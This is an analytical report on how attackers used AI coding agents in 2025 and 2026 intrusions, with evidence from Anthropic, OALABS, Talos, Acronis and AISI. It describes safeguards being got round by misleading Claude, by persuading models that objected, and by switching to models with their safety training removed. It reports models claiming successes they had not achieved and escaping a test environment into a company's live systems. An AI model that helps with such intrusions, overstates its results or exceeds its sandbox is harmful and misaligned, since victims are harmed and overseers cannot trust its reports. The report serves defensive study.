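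Anthropic's automated monitoring flagged the activity in mid-September, within two weeks of the group's first confirmed attack. Staff then spent ten days banning accounts, notifying targets and working with the authorities. The company published its report on 13 November. In December, Logan Graham, who heads the Anthropic team that studies its models' dangerous abilities, testified under oath in Congress. His testimony appears in the House Committee on Homeland Security's *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026).

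Graham said that most of the intrusion attempts failed, but some coverage gave the opposite impression. CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* opens by saying the hackers breached at least 30 organisations, but that was the number they targeted.

Anthropic said it was highly confident that the Chinese state sponsored the group. Graham cited the network the attackers used to hide their location, their choice of targets, and their working hours, which matched Chinese office hours and included breaks for lunch and national holidays. Another group could imitate those hours, but Anthropic told CyberScoop that it had further evidence it could not disclose. A spokesman for China's Foreign Ministry said that China does not support hacking, according to *Security researchers question whether coding agents allow unprecedented automated attacks*.

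### What Claude and the operators each did

The framework that the attackers built around Claude divided each attack into small tasks and gave them to several copies of the model. They also misled Claude about the purpose of the work. Anthropic divides the campaign into six phases:

| Phase | Claude's part | People's part |
|---|---|---|
| Setting up | Very little | Built the framework and chose the targets |
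| Reconnaissance | Surveyed several targets at once and looked for weaknesses | Gave general directions and reviewed the results |
| Breaking in | Found and tested vulnerabilities, then exploited them | Approved the move from testing to attack |
| Lateral movement | Collected login details and worked out which systems they opened | Reviewed the login details and authorised their use |
| Collection | Searched databases and sorted the contents by intelligence value | Approved what to take |
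| Documentation | Recorded each step and its results | Used the records to plan further work |

Anthropic gave example timings for two parts of this process. In the first, Claude spent 1 to 4 hours finding a vulnerability, working out how to exploit it, breaking in and looking around. An operator spent 2 to 10 minutes reading its findings and approving the break-in. In the second, Claude spent 2 to 6 hours using stolen login details to search a database, copy the data, pick out what might be valuable and write a summary. An operator spent 5 to 20 minutes reviewing the results and approving what to take.

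The two approvals gave people different amounts of control. Claude waited for permission before breaking in. In the database example, the approval came after Claude had created a hidden account for later access and saved the data, so the operator was mainly deciding what to keep.

Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat-intelligence team, told CyberScoop that building the framework was the hardest part and took a lot of human work. After that, an operator could enter a target and click a button. But a person had to review Claude's list of a target's systems before Claude started testing them. Anthropic estimated that each campaign had perhaps four to six critical decision points. Klein said this was why the company had not called the operation "fully automatic or fully agentic". The House Committee on Homeland Security's *Homeland Republicans Request Anthropic, Google, Quantum Xchange Testimony*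 (2025) was similarly cautious, describing the operation as "AI-Assisted, Partially Autonomous".

### What the 80 to 90% measures

Anthropic has described the 80 to 90% figure in several ways. Its full report says that Claude did that share of the tactical work, while people contributed 10 to 20% of "total effort". Its shorter summary says that Claude performed that share of the campaign. Graham's written testimony applies the figure to the campaign's tasks, and his opening statement applies it to work that people previously had to do. These measures could differ widely, since a few difficult tasks may take more effort than hundreds of easy ones.

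A count of tasks also depends on how finely the work is divided. If Claude does one job and a person makes one decision, each has done half the tasks. If the framework splits Claude's job into nine parts, Claude's share rises to 90%, although the work is the same. Anthropic has not published its count or explained what it treated as a task. It says only that it analysed the pace of the operation, the number of requests and the patterns of activity.

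The timed examples do not produce the same figure either. If short reviews followed short runs and long reviews followed long ones, human review took about 3 to 5% of the combined time. If the longest review followed the shortest run, the share would be 14%. The 10 to 20% estimate presumably includes other human work, such as setting up each attack.

The requests came at several per second, which shows that nobody was typing each one. Anthropic treats this speed as proof that the model was working autonomously, but some of the automation came from ordinary software that people had written in advance. The attackers' own program kept track of progress and moved each attack from one phase to the next.

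The percentage probably leaves out much of the human work before and after Claude's part. Anthropic's description does not suggest that the figure includes the weeks or months that building the framework may have taken. Anthropic found signs that the attackers passed their access to other teams for longer-term operations, but Anthropic could see only what the group did with Claude, so it could not measure those teams' work.

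Even an exact figure for Claude's share of the work would not show how much expertise the operators needed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an operation requires six decisions from its operator and fails if any is wrong. An operator who gets each decision right 95% of the time succeeds in about 74% of operations, while one who gets each right 70% of the time succeeds in about 12%. Both could spend the same amount of time on each decision, so Claude's share of the work would be the same.

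The estimate is more useful as a measure of scale. If people need to do only 10 to 20% of the work an operation used to take, the same staff can run five to ten times as many operations. Graham similarly gave a preliminary estimate that Claude had let one operator do the work of a ten-person team. These estimates support the view that agents increase how much skilled operators can do, but they are much weaker evidence that agents replace the operators' skill.

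### False findings

Claude reported login details that did not work and presented public information as important discoveries. According to Graham, it also sometimes claimed to have succeeded when it had failed. Anthropic called these errors an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. *From AI-assisted to AI-orchestrated*, an analysis by Irregular, a security company that works with AI laboratories, concludes that checking Claude's claims slowed the campaign.

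Anthropic has not published an error rate, so outsiders cannot tell how large an obstacle the errors were. Anthropic described careful checking, which is hard to reconcile with reviews that took as little as two minutes. Perhaps the timings cover only the approvals, and the checking happened separately.

The difference affects how many attacks one person could run. Based on the timings in the database example, an operator could in principle supervise about 20 runs at once. If each run also needed half an hour of checking, that number would fall to between three and seven.

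Some false findings are also harder to catch. A framework can automatically test whether a password works, but recognising that a supposedly secret document is already public, or that a genuine one is worthless, requires knowing about the target and what the intelligence service wants.

### Objections and replies

The most common complaint was that Anthropic published no indicators of compromise, such as the attackers' internet addresses or the fingerprints of their files. The security researcher Kevin Beaumont wrote that the report contained no actionable intelligence. The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* contrasts the report with one the security company Volexity published a month earlier, which included indicators for a group that also appeared to have links to China. BleepingComputer's *Anthropic claims of Claude AI-automated cyberattacks met with doubt* (2025)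 says Anthropic did not answer the site's requests for technical information.

Klein replied that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with technology companies and research laboratories. Graham later testified that the company had taken steps to share them with partners, including other AI developers. Some defenders could therefore use the information, but sharing it privately does not let the public check Anthropic's account.

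Indicators alone would not show how autonomous the campaign was. Jen Easterly, a former director of the US cybersecurity agency CISA, wanted to know how often people had intervened, where the model had failed, and which tasks standard tools could have done just as well. The answers would be much better evidence of the operators' skill.

Anthropic did not name any victims, and none of the targets appears to have spoken publicly. Jeremy Kirk, an analyst at the security company Intel 471, told the Australian technology publication Information Age that it would be useful to hear from one of them. Organisations often have legal and commercial reasons to keep quiet about a breach, so their silence would be unsurprising even if Anthropic's account were accurate.

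Other critics thought the attacks were too ordinary to justify the attention. Graham acknowledged that the campaign had produced no fundamentally new techniques. In Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack*, Katerina Mitrokotsa, a cybersecurity professor at the University of St. Gallen, says that existing frameworks and scripts could be similarly efficient. Mike Wilkes, who teaches at Columbia University and New York University, considers the attacks trivial but thinks it matters that an AI largely coordinated them.

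The test-network experiments give Wilkes some support. Caldera, which uses no language model, largely failed on networks where a model in a good framework succeeded. This doesn't prove that GTG-1002 needed a model, because its targets were different and skilled people could have written scripts to attack them.

Anthropic's percentage was for Claude's share of the work. The company has not said what proportion of the group's requests Claude accepted, or how often Claude's actions succeeded. TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked* quotes an objection that misunderstands the figure. The security specialist Dan Tentler asked why models would give attackers what they wanted 90% of the time when other users had more trouble.

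Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it odd that Chinese state hackers would use a closely monitored American model instead of a private one, and suggested that they wanted to be noticed. Graham said they used it because American models were the most capable. The group also worked hard to hide its location and purpose, which makes a deliberate public message less likely. It would not be the only espionage group to risk using a monitored model. Anthropic has since reported that a group whose methods and targets fit Russian state espionage used Claude against more than 20 organisations.

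Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Anthropic of frightening people so that governments would regulate open-source models out of existence. Anthropic did use the case to argue for policies it wanted. Graham asked Congress to expand government testing of AI models and keep restrictions on the sale of advanced chips to China. Meta had an opposing interest, because it released models that such rules could affect. Neither interest is evidence of whether the intrusions happened. Graham's factual claims carry some extra weight because he made them under oath and lying to Congress is a crime, but he was still describing his employer's own investigation.

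Information Age reports that Beaumont tried to replicate the attack and found that "it doesn't actually work" because of a bug that a language model had probably introduced. This is not evidence that GTG-1002's framework failed, because Anthropic published no attack code that he could have run, and the article does not say what software he tested.

MITRE has met one of the critics' requests by mapping the campaign to ATT&CK techniques, which helps defenders compare it with attacks they already know. The mapping relies on Anthropic's account for every technique. MITRE's summary describes operations up to and including exfiltration "at approximately 30 entities", but Anthropic confirmed intrusions at only a handful.

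### Corrections and later evidence

The day after publication, Anthropic corrected an error in its summary. It had written that Claude made thousands of requests per second, and changed this to thousands of requests, "often multiple per second". The correction does not directly affect the 80 to 90% estimate, but it removed one of the most striking claims about the campaign's speed.

In June 2026, Guru and colleagues added that the group had compromised government and critical infrastructure targets in more than one country. They counted 30 ATT&CK techniques in its activity, compared with a median of 16 for the malicious accounts they studied. Dozens of attackers they rated as medium risk used a similar number. They still gave GTG-1002 the maximum risk score of 100 because of how it used an agent to link the stages of its attacks.

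These details also come from Anthropic, so they clarify its account without confirming it. By September 2026, Anthropic was calling it a "suspected state-sponsored campaign", which sounds less certain than its original attribution. It did not announce a change in its assessment, and the difference may only be in wording. The congressional hearing included no victims or government investigators who could have supplied independent evidence. Later automated attacks make the account more plausible, but they don't show what happened at these 30 organisations.

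### What the campaign implies for less skilled attackers

GTG-1002 had programmers who could build the framework, a network for hiding its activity, and people who could judge Claude's results. It apparently also had other teams ready to use the access it gained. A low-skilled group might now download a public framework, but it would still have to choose suitable targets, recognise false findings and know how to use the stolen data.

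Most of the group's attempts failed, even with these advantages. Beginners using the same framework and the same 2025 model would probably have done worse against the same organisations. But a criminal who wants any saleable data can look for poorly defended targets instead of attacking governments or large technology companies, and newer models can do more without expert help.

Between the operators' approvals, Claude could work for hours at a time without detailed instructions, looking for weaknesses, using stolen login details and searching databases. It could in principle do the same for a beginner who did not understand those steps. But GTG-1002's operators were not beginners, so their success cannot show whether a beginner would have made good enough decisions at the approval points. The logs that low-skilled attackers left behind in 2026 are better evidence on that question.

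## What attackers of different skill have done with agents

The fullest public record of a beginner attacking real companies with an agent comes from a server he had broken into. According to OALABS's *Captured Logs Reveal Hackers Using Claude and Codex to Breach Companies*, published in June 2026, the server's owner noticed the intrusion, downloaded the attacker's working directory before cleaning the machine, and passed it to the researchers. The directory contained more than 1,000 sessions from Claude Code and OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, as well as tools the models had written and records of break-ins at at least 14 companies.

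### A beginner with a stolen agent

The attacker typically gave a vague instruction about a target and left the rest to Claude. The agent looked for services exposed to the internet, identified likely weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them, confirmed that it had got in and collected data. RAND had inferred from practice challenges that beginners could work this way, and this beginner did so against real companies. He used models at least a generation behind the frontier, which OALABS identified as Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2-Codex. Across all the sessions, Claude raised only nine policy violations and Codex one, and he usually got the help he wanted in the end.

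The attacker probably knew a little about running servers. His copy of Claude had belonged to a software developer who used it for website design. An intruder, apparently the same man, broke into the developer's server on 2 February and copied the whole installation to another machine two weeks later. Help Net Security reports that he had archived other stolen installations too, so he may have done this routinely. But according to the logs, he also used Claude for this break-in, so it is weak evidence of his own ability.

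He had much more trouble making money. For each successful break-in, Claude wrote a report estimating what the stolen data might be worth, and ranked the victims in a list titled "Goldmine". Most of the policy blocks came at this stage. The attacker eventually got a list of ways to make money, including extortion and selling access to other criminals. According to an article that HEAL Security reposted, he also copied an encrypted wallet from a system holding close to 70 bitcoin, then had Claude plan how to guess the password using 14 computers he had already compromised. Nothing in the logs confirms that this worked or that he earned anything.

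He also gave away his identity. He asked Claude to help edit his CV, which contained his full name, location, education and LinkedIn profile. A more experienced attacker would probably have done this on a different computer. Later, while looking into a possible break-in on one of his own machines, he confirmed his home internet address to the agent. The researchers believe he is a young man in Addis Ababa.

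### More and less skilled users in the Talos logs

The OALABS case includes no expert to compare the attacker with. Cisco Talos examined logs from many attackers in August 2026, which makes it easier to see what skill added.

One of the least skilled attackers, who had little understanding of programming, had the model build a basic tool for flooding websites with traffic. The attacker appeared to control nearly 2,000 Android televisions that could send the traffic, but some of them failed to connect properly, and the attacker depended on the model to fix the problem. By then the model had begun to object, probably because of the number of devices involved, and the attacker had to keep persuading it to maintain the tool.

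Another user, who ran a large email operation, shows why a single scale of skill can mislead. Talos rated this person intermediate to advanced at bulk email but novice to intermediate as a developer. The system sent real messages to old addresses to find out which still worked, and its database could hold tens of millions of records. The operator often specified only the desired result and left the AI to build it, and much of the AI's later work was repairing its own mistakes. A standard check of whether messages were genuine failed throughout the recorded period, and Gmail began to limit the mail. But the operator knew enough about email to notice when the statistics looked wrong, as when a report showed all 2,050 messages in a batch as delivered.

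The francophone credential thief was also between beginner and expert. Talos judged this person a novice-to-intermediate developer but an intermediate intruder, able to manage a large list of targets and organise stolen data. The thief used AI to turn public research on a known web flaw into an automated system for stealing passwords and access keys. Its target list contained 9,180 computers, and the recovered output came from 54:

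54 ÷ 9,180 ≈ 0.6%, or about one in 170

This is only a rough success rate, because Talos does not report how many of the computers had the flaw or how many the system attacked. The thief's notes refer to a starting list of 90 million web addresses, so even a much lower rate could have produced many victims. The tools mislabelled some vulnerabilities, and some features did not work as described. Automation made up for these faults because the thief could take whatever the system found and ignore the failures.

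Among the more capable attackers, the operators of a private toolkit called Hephaestus divided intrusions among more than a dozen specialised agents. The toolkit could carry out an intrusion from reconnaissance to establishing lasting access without human action. Its operators ran several campaigns over a number of months and compromised victims mainly in Southeast Asia.

The amount of work an agent did was a poor guide to what it achieved. One Chinese-speaking operator's assistant performed more than 4,200 actions over two sessions. It obtained recordings from live-camera platforms but failed to take control of a server. A Brazilian Portuguese speaker, whom Talos rated a junior-to-intermediate security practitioner, had a model try about 1.9 million passwords against a website, but none worked.

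This study is limited evidence that results follow skill, because Talos inferred people's skill largely from the same logs and tools it used to assess their results. It recovered no conversations from the francophone thief, for example, so it had to judge the thief's ability from instruction files, code and output. If researchers call people novices partly because their tools are poor, they will naturally find that novices have poor tools. Evidence of an attacker's ability before they used AI would allow a fairer test. The email operator's case comes closest to providing it, since public complaints about the same business date back to 2009.

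### Twelve agents and about ten victims

*BOSSAI*, published by the security company Acronis in November 2026, describes a more elaborate system. Acronis attributed it to one operator in Taiwan who had set up 12 agents with different roles, such as maintaining servers, scanning for weaknesses and attacking. Some of the agents were idle, according to Lagonsin's *Taiwan operator used 12 AI agents in cyber attacks* (2026). The operator aimed the agents at hundreds of organisations in at least 11 countries. They collected data from or gained access to about ten of the organisations, according to The Hacker News' *Taiwan-Based Hacker Used BOSSAI AI Agents to Steal Taipei Emergency Dispatch Records* (2026).

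The agents took emergency dispatch records covering seven districts of Taipei. They also got into a dispatch supplier's database, which still had its default password. In Thailand, they selected 489 potential targets at 45 institutions and took data from three universities. The Hacker News points out that Acronis's summary says the breaches led to the theft of medical data, while its detailed account of a Taipei patient platform says only that the records were exposed.

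The system made mistakes that an attentive person might have avoided. One tool falsely reported a critical flaw at a national disaster-response centre. The agents could not communicate with each other, so the operator copied output between them by hand. He had told them not to bother him, and they skipped potentially lucrative targets, including a Honduran military base, because they classified these as outside their instructions.

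Safeguards made more difference here than in the OALABS case. Commercial models helped build the system but repeatedly refused to carry out attacks, so the operator switched to models with their safety training removed, which he ran on his own equipment. Acronis found that these models were less effective and lacked computing power.

The system reached about ten organisations, and building and running its dozen agents takes considerable technical ability. The OALABS attacker got into at least 14 by giving vague instructions to a better model. This is weak evidence that access to a good model can matter more than the operator's engineering, because the targets differed and nobody knows how many the OALABS attacker tried.

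Acronis was highly confident that BOSSAI had a single operator, and found no clear purpose beyond compromising as many organisations as possible, presumably for money. But less than two weeks later, Taiwanese investigators said they suspected three people of running the system (張, 2026, *駭客入侵消防救護系統！賣OHCA資訊協助殯葬業搶大體 桃園消防局：已調整安全機制*). The investigators allege that from April the group stole dispatch details of people whose hearts had stopped and sold them to funeral businesses, which could then reach the families before competitors.

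蕃新聞's *駭入消防救護系統、截聽派遣無線電搶喪葬生意 中壢警溯源再逮4人2人羈押* (2026) adds that the three suspects had backgrounds in information technology. Police traced them through a customer. In September, police arrested a man who allegedly ran an unregistered funeral company and lied to bereaved families, then investigated how he learned of deaths so quickly. A court ordered two of the three suspects held, and prosecutors released the third on bail. If the allegations are correct, Acronis's analysis of a server with more than 90,000 files missed two participants and the way the group made money.

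### The cases Anthropic reported in September 2026

Anthropic saw a wider range of attackers than either OALABS or Acronis, because it could look across its own customers. Its September 2026 report covers five main groups that used Claude to break into networks:

| Operators | Known background | Results | Mistakes or limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| One French-speaking hacktivist | Not reported | Got inside at least 14 of 42 targets and took an estimated 12 to 26 GB of data | None described |
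| Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters | Members of an established data-theft and extortion network | Took over a terabyte from one technology provider and data on about 200 customers of another company | One exposed a server address and login details |
| Chinese-speaking group, including two undergraduates | Computing students, one of whom had interned at a security company | Targeted about 50 organisations; took data from an education company and a government agency | Many of the software flaws it found were only possible ones |
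| Russian-speaking criminal | Earlier intrusions at hotel-booking and financial companies | Took about 26 GB from one victim; attacked about 30 AI companies in four days | Never reached the unreleased Claude model that was the stated goal |
| Russian-speaking espionage group | Methods and targets consistent with state espionage | Took email from at least eight organisations and over 300,000 national identity records | None described |

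The hacktivist case is some of the best evidence that agents can replace skill. Anthropic presents it as an example of AI turning "low-level" activists into advanced attackers. Claude helped develop an exploit for a previously undocumented flaw, and the exploit worked on at least four websites. The hacktivist also infected one victim's backups, so that restoring them would let the attacker back in, and built a service for looking up people linked to a political movement. However, Anthropic does not describe what this person could do before using Claude. The case would be much less surprising if the hacktivist was already a skilled programmer, even one with no history of hacking, than if they had never written software.

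The ShinyHunters affiliates often gave Claude a general goal and, according to Anthropic, may not have understood the networks they were attacking. Agents did nearly all the work in one theft, which took about 34 hours and captured access tokens from more than 40 organisations. But members of the wider operation already knew how to profit from stolen data. They extorted victims and resold access, and one ran an online shop for stolen payment cards. Another claimed to have collected rewards of $2,000 and $5,000 for reporting security flaws to two of the companies they were extorting.

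In one of these intrusions, an affiliate went from a single stolen login token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. In the six-hour credential theft described in Google's September 2026 report, agents helped build the operation as well as launch it. Building such an operation used to take both expertise and time, though this criminal may already have had the expertise.

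The Russian espionage group used agents to monitor whether security products detected its malware, and to alter and rebuild the malware until the products no longer detected it. People stepped in mainly to improve these workflows. Such automation could eventually reduce the skill needed to stay hidden, but an experienced group had designed this process.

Anthropic found that people still played a large part in choosing targets, reviewing results and deciding how to make money, much as GTG-1002's operators had kept control of the main decisions in 2025. Several of the most serious break-ins came from operations in which a person directed every step, so how much an agent did by itself was not a good measure of the harm.

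### Who leaves logs behind

Talos studied records that hackers had accidentally exposed, Axios reported. If beginners make such mistakes more often than experts, beginners will be overrepresented in the recovered logs.

Beginners could be heavily overrepresented in the logs that researchers recover. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 500 beginners and 500 experts use agents for attacks, and that 10% of the beginners and 1% of the experts expose their logs. Researchers would recover 50 sets of logs from beginners and five from experts, so beginners would account for 91% of the logs but only half of the attackers. The five experts might also be unusually careless, so their results could understate what a typical expert achieves.

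Recovered logs are almost useless for testing whether experts conceal themselves better, because everyone in the sample has already made at least one serious mistake in hiding their activity. The OALABS attacker's CV is a striking example of poor concealment, but we would not know about a beginner who had kept his records safe. Anthropic's report has the same limit, since it can describe only the attackers that the company detected.

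Beginners who achieve nothing may also be missing from the evidence. The OALABS logs came to light because the attacker broke into someone's server and the owner noticed. If his agent had failed every time, there would have been no logs on that server. His case shows that a beginner can breach many companies, but not what proportion of beginners do. Talos's sample is better in this respect because it includes people who achieved little, while Anthropic deliberately chose its most notable cases.

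Logs from the server that ran an attack can also miss sales made by phone, in a private chat or in person, as the allegations in the BOSSAI case suggest. The OALABS attacker might have made money in ways the logs did not record, although his repeated requests for ideas make that less likely.

### Easier access, uneven gains afterwards

The case that agents can replace an attacker's skill is strongest for breaking into systems. The OALABS attacker supplied little technical knowledge, yet the agent got into one company after another. Many of the weaknesses in these cases were simple or already known, such as default passwords and unpatched software.

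Using an agent does not guarantee access, however. ZeroFox, a security company, summarises a case from July 2026 in which a China-based attacker let an agent choose targets, research weaknesses and launch attacks with minimal human input. The agent compromised no servers. The attacker had switched to the Chinese model DeepSeek after safeguards on Claude and OpenAI's models blocked the work, so the choice of model may partly explain the failure.

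Keeping access seems to have depended more on skill, although the evidence is thinner. One Turkish-speaking criminal in the Talos study, rated intermediate, mined cryptocurrency on other people's computers. The network peaked at 582 machines, but an automatic method for restarting the software worked on relatively few of them, and the operator devoted much of their later effort to recovering lost machines. The Russian espionage group automated much of the work of keeping access to victims' accounts. The hacktivist's infected backups may be an exception, but they would be a clear one only if the hacktivist had started with little skill.

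Profit is harder to attribute to agents. The cryptocurrency operation brought in payments, but Talos found no direct link between the recovered AI conversations and the tools that earned the money. CloudSEK's *AI agent driven offensive operation crypto wallet credential compromise* reconstructs about three weeks of activity in July 2026 from recovered agent sessions and reports evidence of wallet theft, so some attackers who relied on agents may have profited.

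Knowing who would pay appears to have mattered at least as much as knowing how to hack. The ShinyHunters affiliates had victims to extort and customers for stolen data. The BOSSAI group allegedly knew that a funeral business would pay to hear of a death before its competitors. The OALABS attacker had data from at least 14 companies and a list of ideas from his agents, but apparently no buyer. This supports the view that agents multiply what people already have, if that includes contacts and market knowledge as well as technical skill.

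Espionage requires a similar kind of knowledge. The Russian group stole the software for a drone's vision system and spent several days working out its design, its suppliers and the details of an unannounced product. A beginner's agent might have been able to copy the same files, but the beginner would also have needed to know that this company was worth attacking and to have someone to give the results to.

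## Whether results hold against defended organisations

Many of the break-ins described so far relied on default passwords or unpatched software, and in nearly all the test networks nobody was trying to stop the agent. Spies often want information from organisations that protect themselves better than that.

### What a passive network leaves out

In a well-defended organisation, software records what happens on each computer and raises an alert when something looks wrong. People or automated systems then respond by disconnecting a machine, closing an account or changing passwords, so stolen login details may stop working within hours. On a passive test network, the passwords never change and an agent can fail repeatedly without triggering a response.

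Agents that succeed by trying many things are affected most when defenders respond to suspicious activity. If each suspicious action has a probability *d* of provoking a response that ends the attack, and the actions are independent, an agent completes *n* of them with probability (1 − *d*)^*n*. With *d* at 1%, an agent that needs 50 suspicious actions succeeds about 61% of the time, and one that needs 300 succeeds about 5% of the time. On a passive network *d* is zero, so both always succeed.

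An agent that sets off alerts from the start still succeeds if it finishes before anyone reacts. A test without responders therefore doesn't measure how likely the agent is to be caught or whether it can finish before they act. AISI has acknowledged that its earlier cyber ranges lacked active defenders, defensive tools and any penalty for triggering alerts, and RAND recommended adding defenders to its own challenges.

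### The Zero Energy range

One of those earlier ranges, The Last Ones, is a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network. Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, in April 2026. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test*, the model finished it in 3 of 10 attempts and got through 22 steps on average. A later version completed it in 6 of 10 attempts and a second range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10.

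AISI then built Zero Energy, which imitates the network of a fictional company doing sensitive commercial research. The security company SpecterOps helped build it, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its security design. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that, unlike The Last Ones, the new range had no planted way in. The corporate, management and research parts of the network were separate, administrators had a dedicated workstation, and the computers ran protective software. Each model started on a machine connected to the network but had no login details for it. Its goal was to gain administrative control of the research department's Windows systems.

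GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The "five hours" in the title of Constantin (2026), *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, refers to the fastest run, which took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50.

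In the earlier test networks, much of the expertise came from exploit libraries, specialised frameworks or an expert's plan. The Astra models received only the objective. They formed hypotheses about the protected services, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour in any of its previous ranges. This is some of the best evidence that a model can supply technical knowledge an operator lacks, although AISI did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker.

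Zero Energy was still easier to attack than a well-run company. It had no security team, and neither people nor AI responded to incidents. AISI had turned off some Windows protections that worked badly in the virtual set-up, and the systems lacked recent patches. A router misconfiguration let the models reach internal systems without first breaking into the outward-facing servers, so the result is much better evidence of their ability to move through a network than of their ability to get into one. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), AISI plans to test the two abilities separately in the next version.

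The range was also small, with no cloud services or real users, so the models had less to navigate but also fewer possible ways in. AISI calls the results "a floor" because a better framework, a larger budget or a human helper might improve them. Twelve successes in twelve runs are consistent with a true success rate as low as about 74%, and all twelve runs were on the same network.

The run times give a rough idea of how a security team might have changed the results. A team that noticed each attack at the start and shut it down within five hours would have stopped all 12 GPT-6.2 Astra runs. A team that needed 16 hours would have been too late for at least half of them. These estimates assume that the model does something detectable early on and would work at the same pace against active defenders. AISI tested neither assumption.

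AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards for the test, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra to the public with tighter ones. An attacker using the public version would therefore get less help than AISI did. How long that protects defenders depends partly on open-weight models, whose safeguards users can remove. In its 2025 evaluations, AISI found that open-weight models trailed the best models by 6 to 10 months. It later measured a narrower gap, but warned that this gap might not predict how soon open-weight models would match the most recent jumps in ability.

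### Experiments with active defenders

*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues, April 2026) describes experiments in which AI agents defended a network while another agent attacked it. The defenders could repair weaknesses, watch for intrusions and respond to them. The researchers tested one defender at a bottleneck in the network, a defender on every computer, and a single defender with full control of all the computers.

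Without a defender, the attacker captured 67 of the 164 hidden strings (41%) across eight scenarios on one test platform. It also took over the networks in the more realistic exercises, which a commercial provider had designed for military, government and business clients. On two networks where the attacker had captured everything, one with 6 computers and one with 30, the best defence reduced its captures to zero. In a military intelligence exercise, defence reduced the attacker's control from all 16 computers to none. Defence of a simulated business was only partly successful, slowing the attacker by a factor of three and reducing the number of compromised computers by 45%.

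The abstract summarises these results as defenders reducing the attacker's success to between 0 and 55%, but that range leaves out an important failure. On the business network, the attacker took 11 of the 13 computers (85%) when a smaller model called alias2-mini was defending, as many as when nobody was. Alias2-mini detected the attacker ten times faster than Claude Opus 4.6 did and removed malware that Opus had left in place. Its early detection made no difference to the outcome because it did not change the login details and locked itself out.

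These results are encouraging for defenders, but some of the benefit came from repairing the network rather than catching an intruder. In hour-long sessions on the test platform, the defenders finished their first round of repairs within 3 to 15 minutes. Few companies would let anyone change every computer that quickly. A defender could also beat the attacker by making the network unusable for everyone, and counting captured strings or compromised computers would not reveal this. The researchers' companies sell security agents and cyber ranges, so they have a commercial interest in the approach.

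In *COHORT*, Frydman, Zilberman and colleagues (2026) checked whether the network still worked, but their attacker could not adapt. Their system first runs a scripted attack on an emulated company network. A group of agents then proposes a change, such as a new firewall rule, writes the commands for it and reviews them. Finally, the system replays the same attack, so any difference in the outcome can be credited to the change.

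The researchers tested 1,782 changes on three networks, against attacks that included ransomware and data theft. With GPT-5.4 mini, 46.7% of the changes disrupted the attack while keeping the network connected, compared with 10.7% when a single agent using the same model did all the work. The standard for success was low, since a change passed if it reduced the attack's progress at all and two basic checks showed that the local network and the internet were still reachable. Combining four successful changes reduced the number of steps the attack completed by 52%, and adding more brought little further benefit.

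A real attacker whose route is blocked might look for another. Frydman and colleagues deliberately excluded this behaviour. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues included it, but their experiment had no human defenders and came before the Astra models. There appears to be no published test of a model from late 2026 against a staffed security team.

### The exploit_agent operation

Real attacks can fill part of this gap. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published on 16 November, describes a system that Google named exploit_agent. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) reports that Google believes the system carried out the first attack that AI ran from start to finish without a human in the loop. Several agents monitored widely used software for security patches, worked out which flaw each patch had fixed,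 then wrote and launched an attack on that flaw.

Victims' data on the attackers' server pointed to French websites in media, entertainment and education. Google described the hackers as Russian-speaking because of comments in the code, but did not name a group or state.

The system favoured speed over stealth and left noisy traces even when it succeeded. Noise matters little to an attacker who will take any unpatched website, but it would matter much more to spies who need to stay inside one ministry for months. The operation is therefore strong evidence of a threat to organisations that patch slowly, but weak evidence that an unsupervised agent could spy on a well-monitored organisation.

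"Without a human in the loop" refers only to the intrusions. People still had to build exploit_agent, and its configuration file included instructions for the user on where to enter keys for AI models. Whether it was the first of its kind depends on the definition, because the Hephaestus toolkit that Talos described in August could also carry out an intrusion without human action. Google considered exploit_agent new because it also automated the search for vulnerabilities.

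Espionage groups may be heading in the same direction. Google also reported that a group linked to China was building an automated attack framework, probably for espionage, and that attackers had used public frameworks against a US aerospace organisation.

### When laboratories' models entered real organisations

During the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta got into real systems during security tests. According to Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, in most cases they used basic methods such as reusing exposed login details. The July break-in at Hugging Face was more sophisticated. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) describes how OpenAI's model discovered new vulnerabilities, escaped its test environment and entered Hugging Face's production network, the live systems the company runs its business on. OpenAI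 has said that Astra, then unreleased, was not involved.

In these incidents, models working on laboratory exercises used the same abilities to get into systems that real organisations depended on. The artificiality of test networks is therefore unlikely to be the only reason agents succeed.

But the testers did not intend to attack these organisations. In the four cases that Anthropic disclosed in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the instructions described a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the internet. Such incidents do not belong in a count of criminal or state attacks, and because specialists ran the tests, they are not evidence of what a beginner could do. They also give no success rate for ordinary organisations, since the public learns about the systems that models entered and seldom about those they failed to enter.

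### Why defenders have less time

In late September, Martin reported that software makers were issuing patches at record rates but that attacks had not risen comparably. Two months later, the NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). Organisations in several sectors had reported incidents involving frameworks designed for red teams. The most prominent framework was Artex, which was reportedly used in a breach at the European Commission.

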